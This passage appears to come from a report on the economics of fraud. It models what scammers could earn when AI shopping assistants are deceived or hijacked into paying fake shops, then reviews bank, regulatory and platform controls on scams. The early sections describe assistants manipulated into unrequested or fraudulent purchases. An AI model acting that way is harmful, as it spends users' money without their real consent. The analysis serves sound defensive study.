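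There seem to be no public data on u, though an assistant's makers can change it more directly than any other part of the equation. People say they want control, but an approval screen protects them only if they sometimes say no. PYMNTS's *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying* draws on a survey of 5,241 consumers in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, who trusted assistants less as they got closer to payment and wanted the right to approve purchases. Forrester's *Consumers Aren't Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* found that most people who would let an assistant fill a basket would not let it pay.

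How often users refuse a payment should depend on what the assistant is trying to buy. Suppose 10% of users let the assistant pay without asking. If a hijacked assistant tries to buy something its user never requested, the other 90% might approve one payment in ten, which makes u 19%. If a deceived assistant asks to buy the coat its user wanted, at a good price, they might approve eight in ten, which makes u 82%. All these approval rates are invented, but the gap between the two cases is probably real. The 20% in the example therefore fits a hijacked assistant better than a deceived one. For a deceived assistant, 20% is a low estimate that would be right only if most users refused to buy from a shop they had never heard of.

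### Low, middle and high cases

The middle case in the table below is the same example. The take is per thousand visits, before subtracting the cost D. The last column shows how much the take changes when one input goes from its low to its high value and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis | Take per 1,000 visits if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
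| Able to pay (w) | 0.5% | 5% | 20% | Assumed | $14 to $560 |
| Manipulated (s) | 2% | 28% | 49% | Based on rates measured on rebuilt scam sites | $10 to $245 |
| Approved or unseen (u) | 10% | 20% | 80% | Assumed | $70 to $560 |
| Kept per payment (G) | $20 | $50 | $150 | Assumed, guided by reported order sizes and fees | $56 to $420 |
| Take per 1,000 visits | $0.20 | $140 | $11,760 | Calculated | |

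The low value of s is slightly above the overall deception rate of about 1% that remained in three models after Wu and colleagues added a one-sentence warning. The high value is the worst model's deception rate on goods that never arrive. Only s is a measured input, but the measurements don't cover Muse or Grok, which placed 72% of the assistant orders on Forter's network in the last week of November.

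The high case is almost 60,000 times the low one, but the inputs are very unlikely to all sit at the same end of their ranges. A more realistic estimate treats the inputs as independent and gives each a 90% chance of lying between its low and high values, with a bell-shaped spread on a logarithmic scale. The take then has a 90% chance of falling between about $3 and $830 per thousand visits, with a median near $50. This range is probably still a little too wide, because u and G tend to move in opposite directions. In a study by Cognizant and Oxford Economics, cited by FashionUnited, 75% of consumers were unwilling to let AI complete expensive purchases alone, so users are most likely to check the largest payments.

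Adoption has the largest overall effect on the estimate. Starting from the middle case, more assistants able to pay or fewer users checking could each quadruple the scammer's take, while worse judgement by the assistants would less than double it. Lowering s from 28% to 2% would produce the largest possible fall, cutting the take by a factor of 14. A company that let its assistant pay more freely but also added the warning could still leave the scammer worse off than before.

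These figures measure what a visit is worth to a scammer. Estimating national losses also requires an assumption about what share of shopping trips reach a scam site. If one in a thousand do, and assistants placed 0.05% of the $15.6 billion in Cyber Monday orders, the middle values of s and u imply losses of about $440 across the United States that day. Losses this small would explain why the reports on planted payment instructions contain no confirmed victim.

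If assistants placed 10% of those orders, the loss would be about $87,000 in a day. Cyber Monday was the busiest day for online shopping on record, so multiplying by 365 gives a deliberately high annual figure of $32 million. With u at 80%, it would be $128 million, and if one trip in a hundred also ended at a scam site, it would be nearly $1.3 billion. That is about 2% of the roughly $70 billion that American consumers probably lose to fraud each year. Some of this loss would occur even without assistants, because the same shop would have fooled some of the same people.

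The estimate excludes investment sites, where a single payment can be much larger than a holiday order. Wu and colleagues' assistants went ahead with 34% of investment scams, compared with 31% of scams where goods or services never arrive. Few people would let an assistant invest their savings unsupervised today. If many did, the average loss would matter far more than the number of orders, as it does in the official statistics.

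### One method, every copy

The middle case treats s as a 28% chance of manipulation at each visit. If a thousand assistants that can pay visit, about 280 would be manipulated, give or take a few dozen. But a method may work on nearly every copy of one model and on no others. The average over many methods could still be 28%, while any single scammer would manipulate either nearly all of the assistants or almost none.

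This makes the most popular assistant the obvious target. Muse placed 53% of the assistant orders on Forter's network in the week to 29 November. The firm HUMAN Security estimates that Muse accounted for about 70% of all retail activity by assistants, according to *Muse Powers 70% Of Agentic Cyber Week Traffic* (Prior, 2026). *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Muse has had more than 20 million downloads. If a method always worked on Muse and never on any other assistant, s would be about 53%, and a visit would be worth 27 cents instead of 14. If it worked only on an assistant with 2% of orders, a visit would be worth one cent.

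The scammer first has to find such a method, and its maker can end it for every user with one repair. A method pays for itself only if it lasts at least

D ÷ (visits per day × take per visit)

days. The following table assumes 300 assistant visits a day, which is an invented figure, and uses the three cases above.

| Cost of preparation (D) | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
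| $200 | 9 years | 5 days | 1.4 hours |
| $2,000 | 91 years | 48 days | 14 hours |
| $20,000 | 913 years | 476 days | 6 days |

A year's subscription to a fake-site kit, plus a little testing, would cost around $2,000. With a method that always works on Muse, the scammer would recover that in 25 days. If Meta fixed the flaw after a week, the scammer would have earned about $560, for a net loss of more than $1,400. To break even within the week, the scammer would need almost 1,100 assistant visits a day.

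If only one method in five works, the income from each success has to cover five preparations, and the time to break even rises from 25 days to 126. Running the method on ten sites at once, with 300 visits each, would repay the five preparations in about 13 days, excluding the cost of the extra sites. Browser warnings do little to stop this, because the scammer can move a flagged site to a new web address. A repair to the model would force them to find a new method.

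AI companies have published little about how long such repairs take, so outsiders cannot tell which of these thresholds matter. Short repair times would limit each incident and also discourage new attacks. If scammers expected a method to last three days, most would not spend $2,000 looking for one, and attacks would come mainly from people with very cheap methods or very large audiences.

The argument applies much better to hijacking than to deception, because a plausible fake shop doesn't exploit a specific fault that could be fixed. The closest thing to a shared fix is a general instruction to check before paying, which lowers s for every fake shop but never ends the problem. Scammers with fake shops can therefore plan for months of income, and they would still earn money from human visitors even if assistants became perfectly careful.

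### Does cash-out limit the total?

A common objection to estimates like these is that something other than persuasion has always limited fraud, such as how much money launderers can handle. If laundering is the limit, cheaper conversations will bring scammers more people willing to pay than they can collect from, and total losses will barely change.

The earlier table of targeting results can be used to estimate how laundering capacity limits the scammer's income. In a population of a million, the scammer found 358 payers when a conversation cost $20, 818 at $2 and almost 1,000 at two cents. If each paid $2,000, they would bring in $716,000, $1.6 million and $2 million. If launderers can handle $3 million, they can process all of this money, and income almost triples as the cost of a conversation falls from $20 to two cents. If they can handle $1 million, income rises by only 40%. If they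 can handle $500,000, they were already at their limit when a conversation cost $20, so the scammer saves on wages but income stays the same.

Victims can lose more than scammers keep, so a cap on what scammers keep only partly caps victims' losses. When a bank rejects a payment or returns it quickly, the victim keeps the money. If an exchange freezes the money after several transfers, the scammer loses it, but the victim may recover it only after a long wait, or never.

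The objection also assumes that laundering capacity is fixed, but laundering is a service that scammers buy. In the invented campaign, payers send about $47 per responder. With human workers, the scammer spends $26 per responder on conversation, messages and fixed costs, and could give launderers up to 45% of the takings before making a loss. With a two-cent model, those costs fall to about $6, and the launderers' share could rise to 87%. Cheaper persuasion therefore lets scammers pay far more for the use of a bank account. Higher fees should attract more recruiters and mules, though not immediately. The growth of the Chinese-language laundering networks suggests that supply can grow on a large scale.

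The cap is therefore most likely to bind for months rather than years, after a sudden rise in payers or the loss of a large launderer. It should also bind more tightly on bank transfers than on cryptocurrency, because banks close each mule account after a few complaints. While the cap binds, cheaper conversation would mostly increase the launderers' profits.

In the invented campaign, a scammer using human workers could spend up to $15 per responder on reaching people, and one using a model could spend almost $35. If many scammers switch to models, they will bid against one another for advertisements and contact lists until much of the saving is gone. This competition limits each scammer's profit, but victims lose just as much, and the money goes to whoever sells the advertising. Competition would reduce total losses only if repeated approaches made people more suspicious, or if the scammers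 were all targeting the same thousand people, who ran out of money.

### Small card payments

Card payments could avoid a shortage of mules, because one merchant account can collect from thousands of people and pay the total into a single bank account. Payment apps help less. If an app closes an account after 20 payments, and a replacement costs the $34 estimated earlier for passing an identity check with a deepfake, each payment costs an extra $1.70. That is about 2% of a $70 delivery fee, but more than half of a $3 charge.

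A scammer can take card payments only until disputes exceed the number that the acquiring bank will tolerate. A fake coat shop reaches that limit quickly, while a $3 software licence would draw few disputes. Subscriptions fall in between. In Wu and colleagues' tests, assistants accepted 26% of the subscription traps, in which a small purchase commits the user to further charges. If a scammer collected $10 a month for six months and paid 15% in fees, G would be $51, about the same as for the coat, but no single charge would exceed $10.

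Small charges require many payers, though. After a 15% fee, the scammer keeps $2.55 of each $3 charge, and would need about 15,700 charges to collect the $40,000 that the invented campaign took from twenty people. Even if no user stopped a payment, assistants with an s of 28% would have to make 56,000 visits on which they were there to buy something and were able to pay.

Those visits are scarce at present. Huxiu cites an Adobe figure of $13.1 billion for Black Friday online sales, or roughly 134 million orders at $98 each. Assistants placed between 22,000 and 535,000 of them, based on the shares given by Manic and Huxiu. If one in a thousand of those shopping trips reached a scam site, there were between 22 and 535 suitable visits nationwide that day. Even if every day were as busy as Black Friday and one scammer received every suitable visit, collecting the $40,000 would take between three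 and a half months and seven years.

For assistants that can spend money, the limit on fraud is still how few of them there are, not laundering or competition. If they placed 10% of orders, the same scammer could collect the $40,000 in about four days, and the limit would instead be how many disputes the bank tolerates.

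## Payment controls that disrupted fraud markets

The banks and card networks that carry a scammer's money can close the scammer's account, withhold the takings, block a customer's transfer or refund the victim. These controls are more likely to hurt a fraud market when only a few firms provide the payment service, when scammers would find it slow or expensive to replace, and when the firm in control gains something by acting. A bank that earns fees from scammers and bears none of the losses has little reason to look at them closely.

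A fair assessment of account closures considers the fall in total fraud, the amount displaced to other channels and the time scammers take to recover, as well as the number of accounts closed. Suppose a bank closes accounts through which scammers took £10 million a month, and £7 million of that soon moves to other banks. The first bank could claim complete success, but fraud has fallen by only £3 million a month. If the scammers replace that £3 million within two months, the closures have cost them at most £6 million.

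### Test purchases from spam shops

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed up a 2011 study in which some of the same researchers had looked for the weakest step in the spam trade. The 2011 team placed 120 orders with shops that advertised through spam, mainly for pills, copies of luxury goods and pirated software. They paid with prepaid Visa cards from an issuer that let them see the records of each payment. Of these orders, 76 got as far as a bank's authorisation, all through just 13 acquiring banks.

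The researchers then compared the steps that a spam shop depends on:

| Step | Concentration | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | One registrar handled almost 40% of the addresses | Under $1 each in bulk |
| Hosting | One provider hosted just over 10% of the web servers | From about $30 a month, on demand |
| Card payments | Three banks handled over 95% of the trade, weighted by spam volume | At least five days and often weeks, plus the loss of money held back |

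Only card payments were both concentrated and hard to replace. When the team placed more orders over the next four months, many programmes had changed banks, but almost all had moved to another bank on the original list, and only one new bank appeared. Very few banks seem to have been willing to take such customers.

However, card payments failed the third test because the banks, in places such as Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts, earned fees from the shops, and selling the goods may not have been illegal there. The researchers therefore suggested that American card-issuing banks could refuse certain payments to blacklisted acquiring banks. A few test purchases would keep the blacklist up to date faster than the shops could open new accounts.

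Unlike most fraudulent sellers, the spam shops usually delivered their goods. Of the 56 orders they charged for, 49 arrived. A shop that ships its goods can keep a merchant account for years, so it has more to lose if that account is closed than a fake coat shop that plans to disappear in a month.

### What happened when the accounts closed

Over the following year, brand owners and card networks pressed the banks to act. A brand owner would buy its own product from a suspect shop, as the researchers had done, and send the evidence to the card network. The network traced the merchant account and told the acquiring bank to deal with it or be fined. In June 2011 Visa also classed online pharmacies as high-risk merchants, raised its fines and required banks that took on new high-risk online merchants to have $100 million in equity capital.

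McCoy and colleagues observed the results from the outside, making 429 successful purchases over two years from 40 sales programmes that used 30 banks in total. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints. An account usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The researchers then checked where the programme took its next payment, and compared those cases with accounts that had closed without a complaint on record.

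| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Went through another bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| Never succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

Complaints clearly drove programmes away from their banks. But they did not put the pharmacies out of business any more often than ordinary closures did, and the pharmacies mostly responded by switching banks. One programme, PharmCash, lost two accounts at two banks after complaints in November 2011. It opened another account at each bank, lost those as well, and then moved to two banks in China.

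Complaints did more damage to sellers of pirated software. Six of 16 accounts is too small a sample to prove much, and some shops had learned to recognise and turn away test buyers, so a failed purchase does not always mean that a shop had closed. The sellers' messages to one another are more convincing. One programme announced that its bank had stopped working and asked its advertisers to stop sending customers. On a Russian-language forum, a participant reported that "all OEM affiliate programs have closed", using the trade's name for this software.

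McCoy and colleagues attribute the campaign's effect to persistence. One large software maker had pursued every programme and then each new account, so any bank that accepted one of these sellers could expect trouble within weeks. But only a brand's owner could complain about sales of its products. Two programmes therefore kept their banks by dropping the software maker's products and continuing to sell pirated copies of other companies' software.

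Some of the pharmacies that survived began to demand a photo of the customer's identity card, partly to keep out test buyers, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders now went through. Others replaced brand names such as Viagra with generic names, which fewer customers would recognise. Many disguised what their payments were for. In 2010 about 90% of pharmacy transactions carried the correct category code, but by the last two months of the study about 70% carried a false one, such as groceries or cosmetics. One software seller ran its payments through a Spanish car-rental agency. By all accounts, attempts to switch to PayPal or Bitcoin failed.

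In the campaign equation, the closures reduced G, the scammer's net gain from each payer, because a bank that closes an account usually keeps the money it has held back. For a large programme, that money could exceed $1 million. At the invented coat shop, with a 15% fee, the seller keeps $68 from an $80 coat if the bank eventually releases the 20% it held back, and $52 if it doesn't. Identity checks and unfamiliar drug names reduced q, the share of responders who pay, and the search for new banks added to F, the fixed costs. These effects didn't depend on how cheaply the seller could find or talk to customers.

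This method works best against shops that impersonate real companies, because a fake shop for an invented brand has no brand owner to pursue it. For shops with invented brands, the card system relies mainly on buyers to complain.

### Refunds that protected fake antivirus sellers

Fake antivirus scams show that relying on victims to dispute charges can fail. The sellers infected a computer or frightened its owner, then charged for a program that claimed to fix the problem. In one wave, Krebs on Security (2010) found that only 163 of 1,678 victims disputed the charge. Victims of an earlier wave, apparently by the same gang, said that their computers had become unusable and that paying was the only way they could find to regain control. The blocking program disappeared as soon as they paid, so many of them may have felt that the matter was closed.

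*The Underground Economy of Fake Antivirus Software* describes how the sellers also refunded persistent victims, the people most likely to complain, to keep them quiet. If the gang had refunded all 163 victims before they went to their banks, it would have kept about 90% of its income and had a clean record with its own bank.

Disputes therefore lowered G only modestly, whereas closing the account would have stopped the income altogether. Test purchases do not have this weakness, because an investigator can report a seller even if no customer has complained. But someone has to want to make them, and the fake antivirus sellers did not depend on any company's brand, so no brand owner had a reason to make test purchases.

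### Name checks and refunds for British bank transfers

Bank transfers have no merchant account to close and no chargeback. Britain has tried two other controls on them. One is Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account before the money leaves. It should lower q for a scammer who claims to be the tax office but gives a private individual's account number. It does much less when the scammer's story fits the name on the account, as when a fake landlord asks for a deposit to an account in the mule's real name.

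The other control shifts the loss from consumers to banks and other payment firms, which since 7 October 2024 have had to refund consumers who fall for an authorised push payment scam, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. A firm may deduct an excess of up to £100, and it can refuse a customer who ignored warnings or took too little care, unless the customer is vulnerable. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or transfers between a person's own accounts, which are all common routes for scams.

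Many banks already gave refunds under a voluntary code, so the change was smaller than it sounds. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, payment firms refunded 54% of the money lost to these scams before the rule and 65% after it. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports a higher rate of 88% for the rule's first 18 months, but that figure excludes all claims that firms judged ineligible.

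The rule's most important change was to make the receiving firm pay half of the reimbursement. Previously, a bank that opened accounts for money mules could leave the loss to the victim or the victim's bank. Because it now shared the cost, it passed the third test, which it had failed before.

### A fall of 21% or a rise of 19%

Whether the rule reduced fraud depends on which British figures one reads.

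| Source | What it covers | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Economics | Consumer scams over Faster Payments, the main instant-transfer system, by date of payment | Down 21% (£73 million a year) from 2023 to the year after October 2024 |
| Payment Expert, on UK Finance data | All authorised push payment fraud, by date the claim closed | Up 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million |
| Business Quarter, on UK Finance data | The same | Up 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million |
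| Frontier Economics | Scam payments abroad from personal accounts | £21 million in 2023, £60 million in 2025 |
| Frontier Economics | Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges | About £59 million in 2023, £153 million in 2025 |

Figures from the trade body UK Finance also show that losses to unauthorised fraud fell by 5% in 2025 (Payment Expert, 2026) and by a further 2% in the first half of 2026 (Business Quarter, *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m*, 2026).

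Most of the disagreement about authorised scams comes from how each source dates them. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. In cases from one firm that represents victims of investment scams, victims took about 18 months on average to realise what had happened. Many of the claims that banks closed in 2025 would therefore concern payments from 2023 and early 2024, before the rule existed.

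That explanation gets weaker with time. Eighteen months before the first half of 2026 was the second half of 2024, and the rule was in force for about half of that period, yet losses were still rising by 22%. Frontier Economics also counted only scams that victims reported within six months, to keep its comparison consistent. This excludes many of the investment and romance scams that UK Finance (2026) says are growing. The two sets of figures are compatible if domestic scams that people notice quickly have become less costly while slow, expensive ones have not.

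The regulator's data are inconclusive. Refunds reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest since the rule began, while the number of refundable claims was 6% lower than two quarters earlier. But the figures include only payments made after the rule took effect, so slow, expensive claims would inevitably be scarce at first and accumulate later.

### How much of the fall the rule caused

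The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison and compared firms with each other instead. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while none of the five that had received the least cut it by more than 23%. This is what one would expect if the rule had worked, because the firms with the most to lose under it improved the most.

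Some of the firms with the worst rates in 2023 were probably having an unusually bad year, and their rates would have fallen even without the rule. Among firms that sent scam payments, the worst five improved by 43% to 88%, while the best five ranged from a 36% improvement to a 64% deterioration. Chance could explain part of that pattern, but not why the total fell. Firms also told the evaluators that the rule had led them to introduce, or introduce sooner, payment holds, specialist teams and closer monitoring of incoming money. The rule very likely caused some of the fall, but how much is uncertain.

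Displacement makes the benefit even harder to estimate. Scam payments abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, were fairly stable until 2023, then rose by £39 million. If the rule caused all of that increase, the net fall was £34 million a year instead of £73 million. Frontier Economics estimates that payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. On this assumption, the rule cost £10 million to £22 million more than it saved, whereas Frontier calculates a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. The rise in payments to cryptocurrency exchanges affects this calculation less, because most firms had already included those payments in the total that fell.

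The estimate could equally understate the effect, because Frontier Economics compare the new level of losses with that of 2023, which assumes that fraud would otherwise have stayed constant. Satyam and colleagues cite a projection that scam losses in six large instant-payment markets will grow by 12% a year. If British losses would otherwise have grown at that rate for the 20 months or so between the two periods, the fall would be about 35%, or £145 million a year. Frontier Economics also found that scam losses per £1 million transferred fell by 36%, from £181 to £116, which supports a larger effect, provided that fraud normally grows in step with payments.

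The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, a smaller drop than in their value, and rose again in the spring and summer of 2025. The increase was mostly in low-value purchase scams and advance-fee scams, and scammers may also have begun to split one large payment into several small ones. Either change would be consistent with scammers trying to stay below the amounts at which banks intervene.

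### Do refunds make customers careless?

Banks have long objected that customers who expect a refund will stop being careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. In its assessment, the Payment Systems Regulator (2024) listed moral hazard among the costs that an £85,000 cap on refunds would reduce.

So far there is little sign that refunds have made customers careless or encouraged false claims. Firms rejected 3% of claims for lack of care over the first 18 months, and 2% in the first quarter of 2026. They rejected 0.2% because the customer had invented the scam. FF News reports that in a survey by the regulator, refunded victims said they felt more vigilant about fraud.

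These tests are weak, however. Banks told Frontier Economics that the standard of care is hard to enforce even when they think a customer has been reckless. One firm used it to reject more than a quarter of its claims and others never used it, so the 3% may reflect how banks apply the standard more than how careful their customers are. A few firms suspect that invented claims have increased but can't prove it. And people who have just lost money to a scam will describe themselves as vigilant whether or not they can get a refund.

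The strongest reason to doubt the objection is that only 24% of consumers had heard of the rule in January 2025, and people can't become careless because of a refund they don't know about. Britain's experience therefore doesn't yet show what happens when everyone knows about the rule. The small purchase scams that became more common in 2025 don't look like the result of carelessness either, because a £100 excess can cancel out most or all of the refund on a cheap purchase.

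### What the scammer loses when a bank refunds the victim

A chargeback comes out of the scammer's takings, but banks pay for British refunds, so the scammer keeps whatever the mule has already passed on. The refund itself therefore doesn't change any term in the campaign equation, and the rule hurts scammers only through what banks do to avoid paying. Warnings and payment holds at the victim's bank reduce q. Closer monitoring at the mule's bank reduces G, because more of the money is still there when the bank freezes the account, and it may also raise what mules and launderers charge.

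Whether such losses stop a scam depends on its other costs. The invented campaign takes $40,000 from its payers after laundering. If controls cut that by 21%, in line with the British estimate, profit with human workers falls 60%, from $14,000 to $5,600. Profit using a two-cent language model instead falls 25%, from about $34,000 to $25,600. Because the model-run version breaks even at a much lower conversion rate, a control that would once have stopped a scam may now only make it less profitable.

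### Zelle and Singapore

A group of American banks owns Zelle, so control over this step is about as concentrated as it could be, but the banks have less to lose from scams than British firms do. The Senate investigation found that the three largest of those banks refunded scam victims only 12% of the time in 2023, while British firms returned 54% of losses even before refunds became compulsory. If the same 12% applied to the amounts lost, stopping a $1,000 scam would save the American banks about $120 in refunds, while stopping a £1,000 scam in Britain would save the two firms involved a combined £650. American banks may still want to protect their customers, but a fraud system that costs $200 for every $1,000 of scam losses it prevents would pay for itself through avoided refunds in Britain and not in the United States.

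The low refund rate doesn't directly affect the scammer's G, for the same reason that a British refund doesn't. It leaves q unchanged because it gives banks little financial reason to interrupt a payment that the customer wants to make. The Senate's figures also don't show how much fraud would fall if the banks had to pay. Moving from 12% to 65% would be a far bigger change than Britain's, with more effect on the banks and a harder test of whether customers grow careless.

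British banks complain that they alone pay for refunds to fraud victims, since technology and telephone companies don't have to contribute. In its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), UK Finance accepts that refunds have helped victims but says that they aren't stopping fraud, and it wants tougher duties on the social media platforms where many scams begin. The Payment Systems Regulator also wants technology and telephone companies to do more, and it plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms scammers use.

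Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect in December 2024, extends liability for phishing scams beyond banks to telephone companies. The bank compensates the victim if it neglected certain duties, such as sending alerts about transactions. If the bank met its duties but the telephone company failed to screen text messages as required, the telephone company pays. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss. Screening should reduce a, the share of people who respond, by blocking fake messages, and the banks' duties should reduce q.

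The framework covers thefts that follow from stolen login details but not payments that victims make themselves, so it would not help someone who had sent their savings to a romance scammer. A firm in Singapore that already performs the listed duties also saves nothing on refunds by doing more, whereas a British bank saves money by getting better at spotting scams.

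## Actions against advertising, calls, hosting and criminal marketplaces

Phone companies, advertising platforms and web hosts can stop a scammer from reaching a victim, while banks can intervene only when the victim is about to pay. Closing a criminal marketplace can cut the scammer off from launderers and other suppliers.

Reducing a campaign's reach lowers N, the number of people contacted in the campaign equation. If the invented campaign could send only 400,000 of its million messages, a 60% cut, its profit with human workers would fall by 81%, from $14,000 to $2,600, because the fixed costs stay the same. An action would have to cut reach by about 74% before the campaign lost money with human workers, and by about 87% if a two-cent language model handled the conversations.

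### McColo and four months of less spam

On 11 November 2008 two network providers disconnected McColo, a Californian company that rented out servers. Some of its customers ran six large botnets from those servers. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that complaints to McColo had achieved little. The providers acted after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation.

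Spam fell as soon as McColo was disconnected, but estimates of the fall ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus, which publishes blacklists of machines that send spam, recorded about 60% fewer delivery attempts. It thinks the lowest estimates came from mail systems that counted only the spam their blacklists had not blocked. The disconnection almost certainly caused the fall, because the infected computers began sending again when another provider, Telia, reconnected McColo for a few hours.

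Much of the missing spam would never have reached a reader. Clayton studied the mail arriving at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Before the disconnection, the provider rejected up to 900,000 e-mails a day because the addresses didn't exist, and afterwards it rejected about 50,000. E-mail from blacklisted machines also fell more than spam as a whole. The spammers' sales therefore probably fell by less than 60%.

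Spam volumes began to rise again after two weeks and returned to their old level after four months, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). eWeek reports that the security firm MessageLabs dated the recovery to February, a month earlier. If spam stayed 60% below its old level for two weeks and then rose steadily back to that level by the end of the four months, spammers lost about six weeks' worth of normal output.

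More than three-quarters of the world's spam had depended on McColo, but after it was disconnected, the botnets' operators could rent servers from other companies. They also still had the infected computers, which were harder to replace than servers. eWeek's *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback* describes one botnet that returned while total spam was still at about 40% of its September level, and soon accounted for up to 48% of the spam that one security firm was catching. Google's security staff thought spammers were also changing their methods to survive another disconnection, so a second one would probably have achieved less.

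### Car-warranty calls and borrowed names

American phone companies seem to have had more success against recorded calls selling car warranties. In July 2022 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telephone regulator, allowed them to cut off a group of companies that it believed had generated more than eight billion robocalls. The FCC (2022) also told certain carriers to stop carrying the calls, and two weeks later it extended this order to every American phone company. The agency's chair called this its first such order and said that car-warranty robocalls had fallen by 99%, a figure from Robokiller, which makes a call-blocking app.

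The order's reach probably explains much of the fall. A caller refused by only some carriers can use the others, but this group had no American carrier left. Nearly all of these calls also seem to have come from a single operation, so the FCC didn't have to find hundreds of small ones.

The 99% figure doesn't cover other robocalls, though, so a group that switched from car warranties to debt relief would produce the same apparent success. The evidence also covers only the months until the FCC proposed a penalty later that year. The penalty of nearly $300 million comes to less than four cents for each of the eight billion calls. That is more than thirty times the cost of a message in the invented campaign, so it would ruin most scams of this kind if the FCC could collect it, which may be difficult because some of the companies were in Hungary and Panama.

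Singapore tried to stop scammers from using trusted names in text messages. A text can display a name instead of a number, and the sender normally chooses it, so a fake message can appear in the same thread as a bank's real ones. In March 2022 the country's telecoms regulator, IMDA, opened a register of these names, and phone companies blocked texts that used a registered name unless they came from the organisation that registered it. In August IMDA (2022) said reports of text scams had fallen to about a third of their level in the three months before the launch. Mobile World Live gives a similar fall of 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022.

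Those comparisons make the register look more effective than it was. The regulator set it up quickly because text scams were surging, and some of the surge would probably have passed without it. Phone companies also began scanning texts for scams in 2022. Only about 120 organisations had joined the register by August, so scammers could still use the name of any company that hadn't.

Registration became compulsory in 2023, and phones now show unregistered names as "Likely-SCAM". By that December, IMDA had close to 4,000 merchants on the register. The label should lower a, the share of people who respond, even when a message gets through. It doesn't affect scammers who write from an ordinary number or through a messaging app, and neither set of figures shows how many scammers switched to those channels.

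### Identity checks for advertisers

Advertising platforms can check who advertisers are before selling them ads, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, mostly hasn't. Horwitz (2025), who obtained internal Meta documents for Reuters, reports that most advertisers need only an account with a name and a date of birth, and can open another account if Meta bans them.

Some platforms restrict a single trade instead. Google limited advertisements for technical support in 2018 because so many of the repair services were fake, and in 2021 it began requiring financial advertisers in Britain to show that the financial regulator had authorised them. It is unclear how much fraud either rule prevented. Restricting a whole trade is fairly easy because the platform doesn't have to tell honest repairers from fake ones, but honest repairers lose their advertising too. Checking for authorisation lets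 honest firms keep advertising, but it works only if the platform also checks that the advertiser isn't impersonating an authorised firm.

Taiwan provides the best evidence on identity checks. A 2023 law required platforms to verify financial advertisers, and in 2024 the government extended the requirement to all advertisers, with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company complied before the deadline.

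Estimates of the effect vary widely. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by up to 29% in the markets that required it (Carrier Management, 2025, reprinting Horwitz's article). Taiwan's digital ministry reported that investment scam advertisements fell by 96% over the year, and scam advertisements that impersonated somebody fell by 94%. The ministry had made these two kinds of scam a priority, and it had also introduced software to scan Meta's advertisements, along with a website where people could report them. Its figures are better read as the result of the whole campaign, and Meta's 29% as the most that identity checks initially achieved by themselves.

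Another Meta analysis helps explain why the checks alone did so little. In Taiwan, unverified advertisers had produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who submitted their details. If that refers to the total amount, a third came from advertisers who submitted their own details or someone else's.

Much of the fraud then moved abroad without any effort from the scammers. An advertiser on Meta can choose several countries at once, and the company's software divides the budget among them. If a scammer spends $10,000 evenly across five countries and Taiwan drops out, the software can raise spending in each of the other four from $2,000 to $2,500. Meta's staff found that revenue from blocked advertisements had shifted to other countries in this way, and according to one document, "This would go for harm as well."

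Verifying advertisers in every country would close off that route. Meta estimated that this would cost about $2 billion to introduce and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion based on its 2024 sales. Google says it has verified more than 90% of its advertisers, and Meta's staff concluded in 2025 that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. Verification doesn't stop every scam, however. Customers of the Lighthouse kit allegedly advertised fake shops through Google, and a fake ALDI shop reached the top of Google's sponsored results.

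Scammers can also rent an account that has already passed the checks. Horwitz told agencies that he wanted to break Meta's rules, and they still sold him access to three advertising accounts for $30 or less each. His advertisements offered a return of 10% a week. They reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, and drew over three dozen inquiries, roughly one for every 550 viewers. Meta's system blocked him from advertising in Taiwan or Singapore.

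### When the platform earns from the fraud

In late 2024 Meta's staff projected that about 10% of the year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it.

A narrower estimate by the staff covers only advertisements with clear signs of fraud. They thought Meta showed users 15 billion of these a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them. That is $1.28 per thousand views, or about 0.13 cents per view, which is very close to the cost of a message in the invented campaign.

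According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only if its software is at least 95% certain of fraud. At that threshold, it will keep up to 19 fraudulent advertisers to avoid banning one honest one. It charges suspected advertisers below the threshold more, which should drive some of them away. Stone said that in tests the higher prices reduced scam reports and slightly reduced revenue.

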